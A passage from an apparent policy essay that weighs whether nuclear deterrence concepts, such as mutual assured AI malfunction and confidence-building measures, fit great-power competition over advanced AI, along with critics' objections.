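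The best-known attempt to apply the idea of nuclear stability to AI came from outside these governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes what it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. It argues that a state close to building AI far more capable than humans could dominate its rivals or lose control of the system. To prevent either outcome, the rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalating to missile strikes on data centres if necessary. Since every major power knows this, none should risk an all-out bid for dominance.

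They argue that this situation already exists, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection. Part of this resembles the narrow concept, because each side stays vulnerable and this is meant to discourage a race.

The resemblance does not extend to first strikes. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, so a country with hidden submarines can wait. Sabotage only works before the rival succeeds, so a government that waits too long loses its chance. The pressure to act grows as the project seems to near completion, even if the government is wrong about how close it is. A country whose missiles stand in known silos faces the same pressure, which the narrow concept of strategic stability was meant to prevent.

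Other critics doubt that the threat would work. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned both the comparison with nuclear deterrence and the assumption that states could reliably sabotage such projects. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *AI Frontiers* that spies could miss a real breakthrough or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one. Supporters can answer that nuclear deterrence also works with incomplete information. That is a fair point about deterring a rival, but it does little to address the risk of an attack based on a mistake.

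China and Russia have not endorsed preventive attacks on a rival's AI projects in their joint statements. In 2025 they condemned "preventive" and "preemptive" strikes as first strikes under another name. They were writing about attacks on nuclear forces, but having said this, they would find it awkward to defend a preventive missile strike on an American data centre. Covert sabotage seems easier for them to accept, because a government can deny it.

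### Where nuclear language misleads

Governments own nuclear warheads, which have one purpose, but private companies build most advanced AI, and the same model can write software, design drugs and help plan a military operation. Anyone who steals a model can also copy it, which isn't true of a warhead. AI has no clear equivalent of second-strike capability either. A country that falls behind in AI still has its nuclear weapons, and it may catch up.

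Describing AI as an arms race also gives officials a reason to resist any restraint. Trump has rejected calls to slow development on the grounds that this would help China catch up (Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*). Once governments think of data centres as missile silos, they may start to treat civilian buildings as legitimate targets.

Perry World House thinks people often overstate the obstacles to an agreement. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so rules made now would apply to military systems that will still be changing for years. It adds that companies have already published some of their testing practices, which governments could cite in an agreement without revealing secrets. Both points are convincing for nuclear command, where officers have good reason to be cautious, but less so for the most advanced commercial models, which companies replace every few months.

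Lonergan prefers to judge the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, because it doesn't restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them. This too has a Cold War precedent. In May 1972, at the summit that produced the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union also signed an agreement on incidents at sea. It set rules for how their warships should behave near one another without limiting the size of either navy. It worked partly because captains knew which manoeuvres were dangerous. American and Chinese officials have not yet said publicly what would count as a dangerous AI incident.
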